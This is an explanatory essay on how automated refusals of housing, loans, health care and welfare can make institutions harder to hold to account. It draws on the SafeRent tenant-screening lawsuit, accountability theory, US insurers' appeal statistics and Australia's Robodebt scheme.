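# Automated refusals and the accountability of institutions

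## What is an automated refusal, and how could it protect an institution from accountability?

An automated refusal is a decision against a person that software makes or effectively determines, such as denying a benefit, rejecting a loan or job application, cutting care, or demanding repayment of a debt. Government agencies, insurers, lenders, landlords and employers issue them. Agencies have done so for decades by programming their eligibility rules into computers, but machine learning has extended automated refusals to decisions that used to depend on a person's judgement. Critics argue that these refusals are harder to challenge than a human official's, and that blame for bad ones shifts from the institution to the software. Some add that institutions buy the software partly for those reasons.

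### One refusal in Massachusetts

In 2021 Mary Louis applied for an apartment in Malden, Massachusetts. She held a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covered about 69% of her rent and went straight to the landlord. Metropolitan Management Group, which ran the building, screened applicants with a score from SafeRent Solutions. Louis later sued both companies, and this account follows her *Amended Complaint* (2022), which quotes the emails.

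SafeRent's model used eviction history and credit records, including debts unrelated to renting, to produce a score between 200 and 800. It did not factor in the voucher. Landlords set a minimum score in consultation with SafeRent, without knowing how the model weighed anything. Louis scored below Metropolitan's minimum. On 27 May an employee emailed her that the screening service "has denied your tenancy" and gave her the service's phone number in case the report contained a mistake.

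At 10:17 on 6 July Louis offered references from two landlords and from employers, to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for at least 16 years. At 10:21 an employee replied, "we do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening." The employee added that she was welcome to re-apply once she felt the screening would turn out differently.

The landlord named SafeRent, the screening company, as the decider. In its motion to dismiss the suit, however, SafeRent Solutions (2022) described landlords as the ones "Responsible For Making Housing Decisions". It also tells rejected applicants, in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, that the property sets the criteria.

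Metropolitan's "cannot override" looks more like a policy than a limit of the software. Louis's co-plaintiff, Monica Douglas, failed the same kind of screening at a building with a different manager. Her own letter of appeal was unsuccessful, but the manager accepted her after a housing advocacy group helped her write another, so a landlord could evidently go against the score.

### Rules, scores and language models

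The refusal Louis received counts as automated even though a person typed the email, because by her account nobody at Metropolitan considered her application after the score arrived. Several kinds of software are used for such refusals, and what a refused person can dispute depends on the kind.

The simplest kind of automated refusal applies fixed rules. An agency translates its eligibility policy into code, or an employer sets software to reject anyone without a certain qualification. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their yearly income, worked this way. Because people wrote the rule, someone can in principle state and defend it. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns that where the written policy is vague, programmers fill the gaps and so make policy themselves. Software applies a rule the same way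 every time, which protects people from capricious clerks, but it can't take account of a relevant fact that nobody foresaw.

A statistical score, like SafeRent's, estimates something about a person from patterns in past cases, and the institution refuses people on the wrong side of a cutoff. Some models predict an outcome, such as missed rent or how long a hospital patient will take to recover (American health insurers face lawsuits over recovery predictions). Others, such as essay-grading software, learn to reproduce people's past judgements. Somebody chooses the cutoff, but nobody writes the rules that produce the score, so the best explanation for why something counts against a person may be that it went with bad outcomes in the data.

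Language models can read a whole file, including letters and medical notes, and write a recommendation or the refusal itself. They can consider unusual facts that a form has no box for, so in that respect they are less rigid than older systems. They also write fluent reasons, but those may not be the reasons that produced the result. A person may therefore receive a far better letter than Louis did and still not know what to dispute.

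### Accountability, and where software can interrupt it

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. This is narrower than the word's frequent use as a loose term for good conduct. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an ombudsman or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone does not qualify, because publishing information obliges nobody in particular to examine it. The consequences can be informal, and many ombudsmen obtain redress without any power to punish. But some consequence must be possible, and for Bovens this separates being answerable from merely volunteering information.

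A refused person does not fit the role of forum well. Louis could question Metropolitan but could not impose anything on it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) treats people who challenge AI systems as forums that make demands "from below". But someone in Louis's position generally needs access to a body with power over the institution, such as a tribunal or a regulator, and may not have it.

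Software can break the accountability relationship at any step, beginning with information. Metropolitan received a verdict and a number without the detailed records behind them, and SafeRent kept the weights secret even from its customers. Justification is also harder, since an employee who has only a score can offer no other reason. One property that used the same product wrote of its rejected applicants, "We do not know why they were denied." If the institution has replaced the person who used to take questions, no one is left to answer them. A forum that gets as far as judging has to decide who is at fault among the data supplier, the model's designers and the landlord who set the cutoff. Consequences may then reach no one because each company blames the other, or they may fall on someone with no power to change the system.

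According to Busuioc's *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), accountability is more complicated when a human makes a decision with software's help, which she considers the usual arrangement in government. The institution then has to account for both how the software arrived at its output and what the human did with it. It can explain one fully and leave the other unexplained.

None of these interruptions has to be permanent. In July 2023 a federal court declined to dismiss the housing-discrimination claims against SafeRent and Metropolitan, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*. SafeRent had argued that it did not make the final decision, as ABC News reports in *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, but it remained in the case. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool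 Suit Approved* (2024) reports that the company settled for $2.3 million and accepted five years of limits on its scores and its accept-or-decline recommendations. The settlement left open whether the score had discriminated. A class action eventually made the accountability relationship Bovens describes operate, three and a half years after a four-minute exchange of emails.

Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI systems and sorted the institutions' responses into six types. These include denying responsibility, restricting people's means of challenge, and avoiding scrutiny, and Louis met something close to each of these three. The researchers chose well-documented conflicts, so their cases can show the range of what institutions do when challenged but not how often they do it.

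### The scapegoat, the sink and the laundry

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which described four barriers to accountability: so many people contribute to a system that no one person is plainly at fault, developers treat bugs as inevitable, software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them, and people blame the computer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates the argument for machine learning.

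Her scapegoat argument is that when a computer takes over a task from a person in a position of responsibility and something goes wrong, people blame the computer. Because the computer did help cause the harm, it makes a satisfying explanation, and people look less hard for the humans behind the harm. But blame requires fault as well as causation, and a computer is no more capable of fault than the bullet in a shooting. Cooper and colleagues note that people may fail to come forward through "genuine puzzlement or intentional avoidance", so scapegoating can happen without anyone planning it.

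The economist Dan Davies describes a different failure in *The Unaccountability Machine*. He uses "accountability sink" for an arrangement that hands decisions to a rule book or standard procedure, so that complaints from the people affected never reach anyone who could change the decision. Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on the book, quotes his test that a sink "has to break a link" between those people's feedback and the running of the system. It also quotes what he calls the fundamental law of accountability, that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. The note's example, which involves no computer, is a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff. A guest whose room is not ready can complain to the clerk, who can offer a voucher but not a room, and the executive never hears about it. If Metropolitan's leasing employee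 had no power to depart from the score, she was in the clerk's position.

"Agency laundering" is an accusation against somebody. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, introduce it with a university department chair who wants to abolish a subfield without angering the colleagues who teach it. She appoints a committee of people she knows to be against the subfield, and when the colleagues protest she replies that it was the committee's decision. On the paper's definition, an agent launders its agency when five conditions hold:

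1. The agent is morally responsible for some matter.
2. It gives another person or process a causal part in that matter.
3. It credits that person or process with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. It thereby obscures how far the outcome was its own doing.
5. As a result, it fails to give a proper account of what happened.

The fifth condition rules out another chair whom Rubel and colleagues imagine, who also knows how her committee will vote but appoints it because she believes in democratic departments. She has laundered nothing, since her committee is not a sham and she has to answer only for setting it up. Metropolitan's case is harder than it first appears. It chose its tenants by a process that it treated as authoritative, and told Louis that the service had denied her. Yet in the same email it said her score was too low under "our tenancy standards", partly admitting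 that the cutoff was its own.

These ideas overlap but differ in focus. The scapegoat argument is about where observers direct blame, which they may misplace without anyone's encouragement. A sink is about whether complaints reach someone who can act on them. A passenger bumped from a flight may know that the airline is at fault and still find no one at the desk able to help. Laundering is about the conduct of a responsible party. It does not strictly require a plan to escape blame, since Rubel and colleagues apply the charge to Facebook's automated advertising categories even supposing the company was merely negligent.

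### Contesting, explanation and recourse

Suppose that a bank's software refuses a woman a loan. The bank explains that a default on her credit file pulled her score below the cutoff. It also offers her recourse, a way of changing her own circumstances to get a better decision next time, by advising her to pay down her credit card and apply again in six months. Neither the explanation nor the recourse gives her a way to argue that the bank was wrong. To contest the refusal, she has to make that argument to someone who can reverse it. She might argue that the default belongs to someone else with her name, or that a default during a long illness is weak evidence of whether she will repay now.

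An explanation helps her contest the refusal, because she cannot easily dispute a reason she has not heard. But a bank can explain its decision fully and still refuse to reconsider it. Recourse can even work against her, because advice on how to do better next time assumes that the refusal was correct.

Her two arguments also face different obstacles. The bank can deal with the mistaken default by correcting the record and running the software again, but the software may have no input for her illness. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), a post on the Blog of the APA, points out that a computer cannot use kinds of data it is not equipped to receive. A loan officer could at least listen to her, though the post adds that loan officers make mistakes and hold prejudices, and that what they take into account may count against the applicant.

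Metropolitan offered Louis recourse by inviting her to re-apply, and SafeRent's consumer files list the factors that would most improve a score. SafeRent also investigates disputed records within 30 days. But Louis did not claim that her records were false. In her complaint, she conceded a "less-than ideal credit history". She argued that it mattered little beside 16 years of paying rent on time, and neither company had a process for considering that argument.

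### Effect, blame and purpose

The critics' case contains three claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

The claim about effect is that automation makes refusals harder to contest than comparable human ones. Imagine a town council that moves its parking permit applications to an online form to save postage. The form has no room for unusual evidence and the council has closed its counter, so wrongly refused residents give up. Refusals have become harder to contest, but the residents all still blame the council, which did not intend this and is embarrassed when it finds out.

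One claim is that automation diverts blame from the institution. This could happen even if refusals are as easy to contest as before. For example, a lender might buy scoring software for speed and keep a well-staffed appeals desk that reverses mistakes within days. If customers and newspapers blame "the algorithm" and never ask who set the cutoff score, blame has still shifted away from the lender.

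The critics' claim about purpose is that institutions choose the software for one of those reasons. This can be true even if the software fails to protect them. An insurer's managers might buy a system hoping that fewer patients will appeal and that the vendor will take the criticism. But patients' lawyers could use the system's records of every refusal to win appeals, and the press could still blame the insurer.

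The claims about effect, blame and purpose need different evidence. Testing the effect requires comparing automated refusals with those of human institutions, which have faults of their own, since bureaucracies had form letters and unreachable superiors long before they had software. Researchers can test the claim about blame with experiments on whom people hold responsible. Purpose is the hardest to establish because it depends on what managers knew and wanted, and an institution that benefits from a barrier did not necessarily build it for that benefit. Louis's emails are evidence about the effect, but they cannot settle it without a comparison. They also show an employee attributing the refusal to a vendor, though this did not persuade Louis, who sued the landlord as well. They contain nothing about why Metropolitan bought the score.

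## How does automation make a refusal harder to contest?

A person who wants a refusal reversed needs a reason to dispute, evidence against it, someone who will hear the challenge, a standard for deciding it, and a remedy if the challenge succeeds. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) treats these as a sequence and describes a way the challenge can fail at each step. Whether automation makes a refusal harder to contest depends on what software adds to each of these failures.

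### Five ways a challenge fails

The simplest failure is to refuse someone without giving a reason. Even institutions that must report their reasons can say very little. Insurers that sell plans on HealthCare.gov, the US government's marketplace for individual health insurance, report to the government why they refuse claims. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that 36% of the reasons they reported for 2024 were "other". Patients may have received fuller explanations than the government did. Automation makes an unexplained refusal more likely when staff have only a score to go on.

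A person can also get a reason without the evidence behind it. Suppose a lender tells a woman that her debts are too high for her income. She understands the reason, but she can't check which income figure the lender used, whether correcting it would change the result, or how the lender treated similar applicants. If a loan officer had made the decision, her lawyer could question him under oath. Her lawyer can't question software, and its vendor may keep its workings secret. Stewart's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a defendant challenged the use at his sentencing of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. He couldn't see how COMPAS weighed the facts about him, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the court to use the score.

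Sometimes people have evidence but nowhere to present it. A website might take down a user's post, tell her when it did, and offer no appeal. Mary Louis had this problem when the leasing office told her it did not accept appeals. Automation adds to the problem mostly through staffing. An office that decides cases by hand already employs people who could review one again, but an office that buys its decisions from a vendor has to pay for reviewers separately and may choose not to.

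Other forums hear challenges without a clear test for deciding them. Stewart gives the example of appeals on social media platforms, where reviewers have unlimited discretion and publish no precedents. Scores add another ambiguity, because someone reviewing a tenant's score could ask either whether the software worked as designed or whether the tenant would pay her rent. A reviewer who asks only whether the software worked will uphold nearly every refusal, even when the prediction was poor.

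Finally, a person can win a dispute and still get no remedy. A credit bureau may admit that a record is wrong but leave it uncorrected, so the next lender sees the same mistake. Offices that keep paper records lose corrections too, but computers pass an uncorrected record to every system that reads it. And if an appeal reverses one result without changing the model that produced it, the person may be refused again the next time she applies.

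Automation most affects reasons and evidence, because a human decision-maker can usually state a reason and answer questions about it, though not always honestly. The lack of a forum, a standard or a remedy more often results from choices about policy and budgets, which an institution could also make if it used paper files.

### Evidence access in 168 legal cases

Stewart also collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions, most of them American, and sorted them by how much evidence the challengers could access. Challengers had full access if they obtained the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue from. They had partial access if they obtained outputs or could infer a pattern from aggregate data. A case counted as a success if it ended in a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment or court order for the challenger,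 or a regulator's formal finding.

Of the 120 resolved cases, challengers with full or partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without access succeeded in 1 of 11. That one success came in California in 2021, when the state's unemployment agency reversed mass lockouts of claimants after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

Detailed explanations did not seem to make up for a lack of access to evidence. In four resolved cases, the institution had explained its decision in detail but the challenger had no access to evidence, and all four challengers lost. Among challengers who did have access, between 92% and 94% succeeded, whether the explanation was detailed, partial or absent.

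These numbers don't show that the losing challengers would have won if they had been given the evidence. Lawyers turn away cases they can't prove, judges may order disclosure more readily in cases that already look strong, and people who get the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their claims. Stewart accepts that selection of this kind almost certainly explains much of the gap, and makes no causal claim.

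The coding adds to the problem. Stewart coded every case alone and recoded 50 two weeks later, reaching the same judgement about evidence access in 47. That tests one person's consistency, but a second coder might have disagreed. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. People with specific claims tend to have better cases, so the rule itself creates some of the link between access and success. The records also conflict in places. Stewart treats lost cases involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as having evidence access in the discussion, but records them as having none in the case list. Some later tables also count 13 resolved cases without access instead of 11.

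Some of these challengers may have lost for reasons other than missing evidence. Three of the losses without access involved Uber or Lyft drivers and depended on arbitration agreements, so the drivers' main problem was that no court would hear them. In six other cases, people suing online platforms had full access but still lost because, according to Stewart, American law shields platforms from that kind of claim.

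The biggest limitation of the claim about automation's effect is that all of Stewart's cases involve an algorithm. Lawsuits over a human manager's hiring decisions also tend to fail without evidence, and Stewart's cases can't show whether they fail less often. The cases do suggest that access to evidence depends on money, since government agencies and other well-resourced challengers had it in all their resolved cases. Disputes over evidence may also cause delay, since 17 of the 28 cases without access were still running, compared with 31 of the 140 with it.

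### What a wrong refusal is worth

Most people who are refused never go to court, and many never complain. The institution benefits from their silence, and a simple calculation shows by how much.

Suppose that an institution saves *s* dollars each time it wrongly refuses a claim. A share *a* of the people it wrongly refuses appeal, a share *v* of those appeals succeed, and each appeal costs the institution *c* to handle. It gives back the saving only when someone appeals and wins, which happens in a share *av* of cases. It pays the handling cost whenever someone appeals. Its average gain from a wrong refusal is therefore:

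*s*(1 − *av*) − *ac*

Suppose an institution wrongly refuses $300 claims, 5% of the people refused appeal, 80% of appeals succeed, and each appeal costs the institution $100 to handle. Only 4% of the people refused get their money, so the institution keeps an average of $288 per claim. After spending an average of $5 per claim on appeals, it gains $283. The appeals process works well for the few people who use it, but it hardly affects the institution's finances. About 88% of wrongly refused people would have to appeal before the gain disappeared.

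This leaves out the cost of issuing the refusal, which automation lowers. Suppose a clerk needs $60 worth of time to find grounds for refusing a claim and write the letter, while software can do both for $1. With the other numbers unchanged, wrongly refusing a $50 claim gains the institution $43 before that cost. If a clerk issues the refusal, the institution loses $17, so it does better to pay the claim without examining it. If software issues it, the institution gains $42. A wrong refusal pays off only on claims above about $68 with clerks, but on claims above about $6 with software. People are probably also less likely to appeal over small sums, since the money may not be worth an afternoon on the phone.

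Software makes claims cheaper to approve as well as to refuse, so it doesn't in itself push an institution towards refusing. But the clerk's time needed to refuse a small claim could once cost more than paying it, and software removes that protection.

A penalty for wrong refusals has to be large if it applies only when somebody appeals and wins. In the $300 example, a fine would apply to only 4% of wrong refusals, so it would have to be $7,075 to cancel the gain. If half of wrongly refused people appealed, the gain would fall to $130 and a fine of $325 would be enough. A regulator could instead audit a random tenth of refusals and fine the institution for every wrong one it found. A fine of $2,830 would then cancel the original gain even if the appeal rate stayed at 5%.

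The formula omits lost customers, lawsuits, and damage to the institution's reputation. It also describes only an incentive, which an institution may not act on. The formula applies to a public agency trying to protect its budget just as it does to an insurer.

### How often people appeal and win

American health insurers publish unusually detailed figures on appeals. Many concern prior authorisation, the approval an insurer requires before it will pay for certain care. More than half of the people in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older Americans, are insured through private plans called Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that these insurers refused 4.1 million requests that year, fully or in part.

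KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the newest figures, for 2025, from 14 large insurers that had to post them under a new federal rule. These insurers refused 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 18% in Marketplace plans and 14% in the private plans that run much of Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes.

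The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined care after a hospital stay, using June 2024 data from 19 Medicare Advantage insurers. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers skilled nursing facilities, and a companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers long-term hospitals and rehabilitation centres. Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* summarises both for the American Medical Association.

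| Refusals | Period | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation | 2024 | 11.5% | 81% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation (large insurers) | 2025 | not published | 67% | KFF |
| Medicaid private plans, prior authorisation (large insurers) | 2025 | not published | 47% | KFF |
| Marketplace plans, prior authorisation (large insurers) | 2025 | not published | 43% | KFF |
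| Marketplace plans, claims after treatment | 2024 | under 1% | 34% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facility | June 2024 | 18% | 95% | HHS OIG |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | June 2024 | about a third | 43% | Henry |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term hospital | June 2024 | about a third | 36% | Henry |

The 2025 appeal rates are missing because the federal rule lets insurers publish percentages without saying how many appeals they received. The fall in Medicare Advantage's overturn rate from 81% to 67% may not be real, since the 2025 figure covers only large insurers and non-urgent requests.

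The sums at stake can be much larger than $300. Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. If 18% of people wrongly refused such a stay appealed and 95% of those appeals succeeded, an insurer would save about $13,200 on average from each wrong refusal, less whatever it spent on other care for the patient.

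These figures show that people rarely appeal. None of them separates refusals by software from refusals by people, so we can't tell from them whether automation has made appeals rarer.

### Why a high overturn rate does not show that most refusals are wrong

In Medicare Advantage in 2024, 81% of appeals succeeded, but only 11.5% of refusals were appealed. Successful appeals therefore amounted to about 9% of all refusals, and the 81% rate can't be applied to the 88.5% that nobody appealed. If a reversal always means that the refusal was wrong, the true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed ones were right, to 98%, if all of them were wrong.

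People who appeal are not a random sample. A doctor is more likely to spend time on an appeal when the patient's case is strong, which would make appealed refusals more likely to be wrong than the average refusal. But some people with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal, which can have the opposite effect. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later.

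When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in Medicaid or Marketplace plans. According to KFF, HHS OIG has suggested that this encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to examine appeals more carefully, which may explain part of their higher overturn rate.

Examining a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed them, avoids the selection problem. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* reviewed a sample of 250 prior authorisation refusals and 250 payment refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts examined all the files, and doctors read the medical records in some of them. The report estimated that 13% of the prior authorisation refusals and 18% of the payment refusals were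 for requests that met the rules and should have been approved. In the same year, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than 80% of the appealed prior authorisation refusals.

An error rate of 13% is far below what the overturn rate seems to imply, but if it held for the 4.1 million refusals of 2024, about 530,000 of them were wrong. Insurers reversed about 380,000 on appeal that year.

The same caution applies to the nursing facility figures. HHS OIG concluded from the 95% overturn rate that some patients had at first been wrongly refused care, and that the unappealed refusals were concerning. It did not conclude that 95% of all refusals were wrong. For long-term hospitals, the same insurers reversed only 36% of appealed refusals in the same month, so a single overturn rate for an insurer can hide very different practices.

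Published overturn rates are also probably lower than *v* in the formula, because they include appeals against correct refusals, while *v* covers only people whose refusals were wrong.

### Hassle as rationing

Low appeal rates would matter less if the people who gave up were those with little to gain. The economists Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, showed how a burden could have that result. They imagine two people eligible for a benefit, one of whom would gain 100 units of wellbeing from it and the other 10. If applying reduces each person's wellbeing by 11 units, only the person who gains 100 will apply. The benefit then goes to the person who values it more, and the agency doesn't have to find out who that is. Nichols and Zeckhauser call such a burden an ordeal, and note that it sorts people best when it is lightest for those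 who would gain most.

Appeals often fail that condition. Suppose the person with 100 units to gain is recovering from a stroke, and appealing would take her 120 units of effort. The person with 10 to gain is healthy, has a lawyer in the family and could appeal with 5 units of effort. The burden then deters the person with more to gain. Some people never weigh the effort because they don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 34% of people with Marketplace plans knew they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

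Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, measured how prior authorisation affects prescription drug use. Medicare's drug programme randomly assigns many low-income people to an insurance plan if they don't choose one. Plans differ in which drugs need prior authorisation, and these patients pay almost nothing for any drug their plan covers. The researchers could therefore compare similar people who faced the same price for the same drug but differed in whether their doctor had to fill in a form to get it.

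The requirement cut the use of a drug by 26.9%. About half of the patients who went without it took a related drug instead, and the rest took nothing. The restrictions saved $96 in drug spending per person per year and cost about $10 in paperwork. Brot and colleagues couldn't tell whether the savings were worth it for patients, because that depends on which patients gave up the drugs. The lost value was about $56 per person per year if they were the patients who valued the drugs least, and about $207 if they were a random group. The estimates of the effect on health were too imprecise to settle the question.

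Prior authorisation has been called an "informative ordeal" because the form gives the insurer information about the patient as well as testing whether the doctor will take the trouble to complete it. By contrast, research has tended to find that the hurdles people face when they apply for benefits themselves screen out people who would gain a lot. An appeal form for an automated refusal can help sort strong cases from weak ones if a reviewer or a program takes the answers into account, but it is only a burden if the answers have no effect on the result.

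The drug study measures the trouble of asking for approval, which may differ from the trouble of appealing. Its data end in 2015, when doctors mostly sent the forms by fax, so this kind of rationing worked without advanced software. It also shows that appeal rates miss some of the people who lose out, because a patient has no refusal to appeal if the doctor never sends the form.

Some critics object even to burdens that sort people well. In *Symposium Ethics of Economic Ordeals*, Eyal and Herlitz describe the argument that it is humiliating to make people perform tasks outside their expertise to get benefits they are already entitled to. That argument is strong for appeals, because someone wrongly refused has already met the conditions.

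### How automation can help challengers

In some ways, software is also easier to challenge than a person. It can leave a record of every decision, it treats identical cases identically, and an investigator can often rerun it on the same case with one fact changed. A manager who turns down an older applicant may not know whether the applicant's age influenced her. If software made the decision, the investigator can change the date of birth and see whether the answer changes.

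Stewart's example is iTutorGroup, whose hiring software rejected applicants over 55. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US laws against job discrimination, could see the pattern by examining results across many applicants. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000.

Repetition also helps claimants when the fault is an ordinary mistake. In HHS OIG's 2019 sample, most of the wrong payment refusals came from human errors, such as overlooking a document, or from system errors, such as faulty or outdated programming. A clerk who overlooks a document in one file may read the next file correctly, so other claimants learn very little from that mistake, but a programming error affects every claim that triggers it, so the first person to prove it establishes much of what the others need to show.

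Automation may make individual challenges harder, but it makes group claims more practical when one rule is used to refuse many people. Ten thousand people who have each lost $300 will rarely find lawyers one by one, but together they have a $3 million claim. If the same rule was used to refuse them all, a court can decide once whether it was lawful, whereas it might have to examine the cases separately if a hundred clerks had refused them for different reasons. A successful group claim can also repay people who never appealed, so the institution can no longer count on a 5% appeal rate to protect its savings.

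Individual appeals could also become easier. KFF notes that AI tools may help patients and doctors write them, and the appeal rate should rise if writing an appeal takes less work.

These advantages depend on whether the institution keeps records and whether challengers can use them. If the institution replaces a model and deletes the old version, nobody can repeat the original decision. A language model may also give different answers to the same file. Stewart proposes giving people who are refused a right to test the system themselves without first filing a lawsuit. Even with records, people may have signed contracts that send their disputes to private arbitration, as Uber and Lyft drivers had.

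Group claims also work best for faults that many people share. The borrower who defaulted during a long illness objects instead that the software had no way to consider her circumstances. Proving that it treated thousands of other borrowers the same way would not get her the loan.

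## What happened in Robodebt?

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used software to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare payments. The software estimated their past income using an unlawful method, and the government later refunded A$746 million. Critics called the scheme Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, had already spent years recovering the same kind of debt with human investigators. Robodebt therefore allows a comparison of automated and human decisions within one institution, which the American appeal figures do not.

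The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated what went wrong. The overview of its report, reposted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains how the scheme worked. A summary of the report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviews the evidence about who knew what.

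### From tax record to debt collector

The process started with software that compared two records of a person's income and flagged any discrepancy. Human Services had the amounts people reported each fortnight while on a benefit. The tax office had the totals employers reported paying them, often for a whole financial year. The first round covered 866,857 discrepancies from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13. The commission inferred that Human Services had kept old matching data that its own protocol required it to destroy.

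Human Services then wrote to each person, by post or through the government's online accounts, and told them to explain the discrepancy on a website. Anyone who disputed the employer's figure had to enter details of what they had actually earned. If a person did not reply, or agreed that the figure was right, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, a method officials called averaging. Where the averaged income was high enough to reduce the person's benefit, the software treated them as having been overpaid by Centrelink and raised a debt.

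The department added a 10% penalty, which it called a "recovery fee". It could legally charge this only if it had evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income. The commission found no sign that anyone had thought about whether such evidence existed.

People still on a benefit had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department began deducting money from their payments, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. For former recipients, the department could use debt collectors, or order the tax office or a bank to hand over the person's tax refund or savings. Software generated the vast majority of these orders. The department could also bar debtors from leaving the country.

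### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$13,000 in all, and then loses her job. From January to June she receives a benefit, earns nothing, and correctly reports no income. Suppose also that she can earn A$150 a fortnight before her benefit is reduced, and that she loses 50 cents of it for each dollar above that.

Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$13,000 during the financial year, without saying in which months. The software divides this by 26 fortnights and gets A$500 a fortnight. It has now moved A$6,500 of her pay into the half of the year when she had none. For each of her 13 fortnights on the benefit, it calculates an overpayment of:

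(A$500 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$175

Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$2,275, and the penalty raises it to A$2,502.50. She owes nothing.

If the employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, the software would have assigned all her pay to those months and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits have irregular work. The law required the department to use what a person earned in each fortnight, because the benefit was meant to help people when they earned little.

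The department had evidence of the problem before Robodebt started. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. Some of those differences may have been small, and some people did owe money, but the method rarely gave the right amount.

### What the department did before

Before Robodebt, Human Services investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, choosing the files most likely to involve a large overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not resolve the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. Officers seldom averaged anyone's income, and when they did, it was usually with the person's agreement.

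Officers had previously needed evidence that a debt existed, but under Robodebt recipients had to provide evidence that it did not. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of cases it had previously investigated in a year.

At first, the department reversed the onus largely without software. In 2015 its staff ran a manual version of the scheme, which also used the tax data to raise debts against people who did not reply. In early 2017 the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, brought back a manual step before averaging, but this did not make the rule lawful, and between 52% and 66% of debts in the following three financial years still involved averaging.

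Software let the government pursue discrepancies on a larger scale. Investigating the first 866,857 at the old rate would have taken 43 years, and the government could plan to pursue them all only because it no longer intended to investigate them.

### Obstacles for people who wanted to object

Many people did not know they had anything to object to, because the department wrote to addresses that were sometimes years out of date. It told a Senate committee that about 5,000 people had not received their first letters, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Communicating with Centrelink*. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, estimated that more than 6,500 people first heard of their debt from a collector.

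The letters also misled people who did open them. An early version asked recipients to "confirm" their tax information. The annual total was usually correct, so people confirmed it, but the letter did not warn them that the software would then average it.

Human Services deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters. The commission found that staff decided this after receiving advice on "behavioural insights", to force people to respond online and so save staff time. The department also told its officers to send people to the website. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that people often could not resolve a problem by phone or at a Centrelink office. The website sometimes crashed, and the department had not tested its screens with users.

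People who got through still had to find the evidence. The scheme covered income from up to five years earlier, but the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some people were ashamed to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients often lacked both a reason to dispute the debt and the records to support their case.

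Staff also could not easily correct mistakes. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist that officers "are not allowed to check the results" against evidence that the person or employer had already supplied. So someone who had sent in the right payslips years before might have to find them again.

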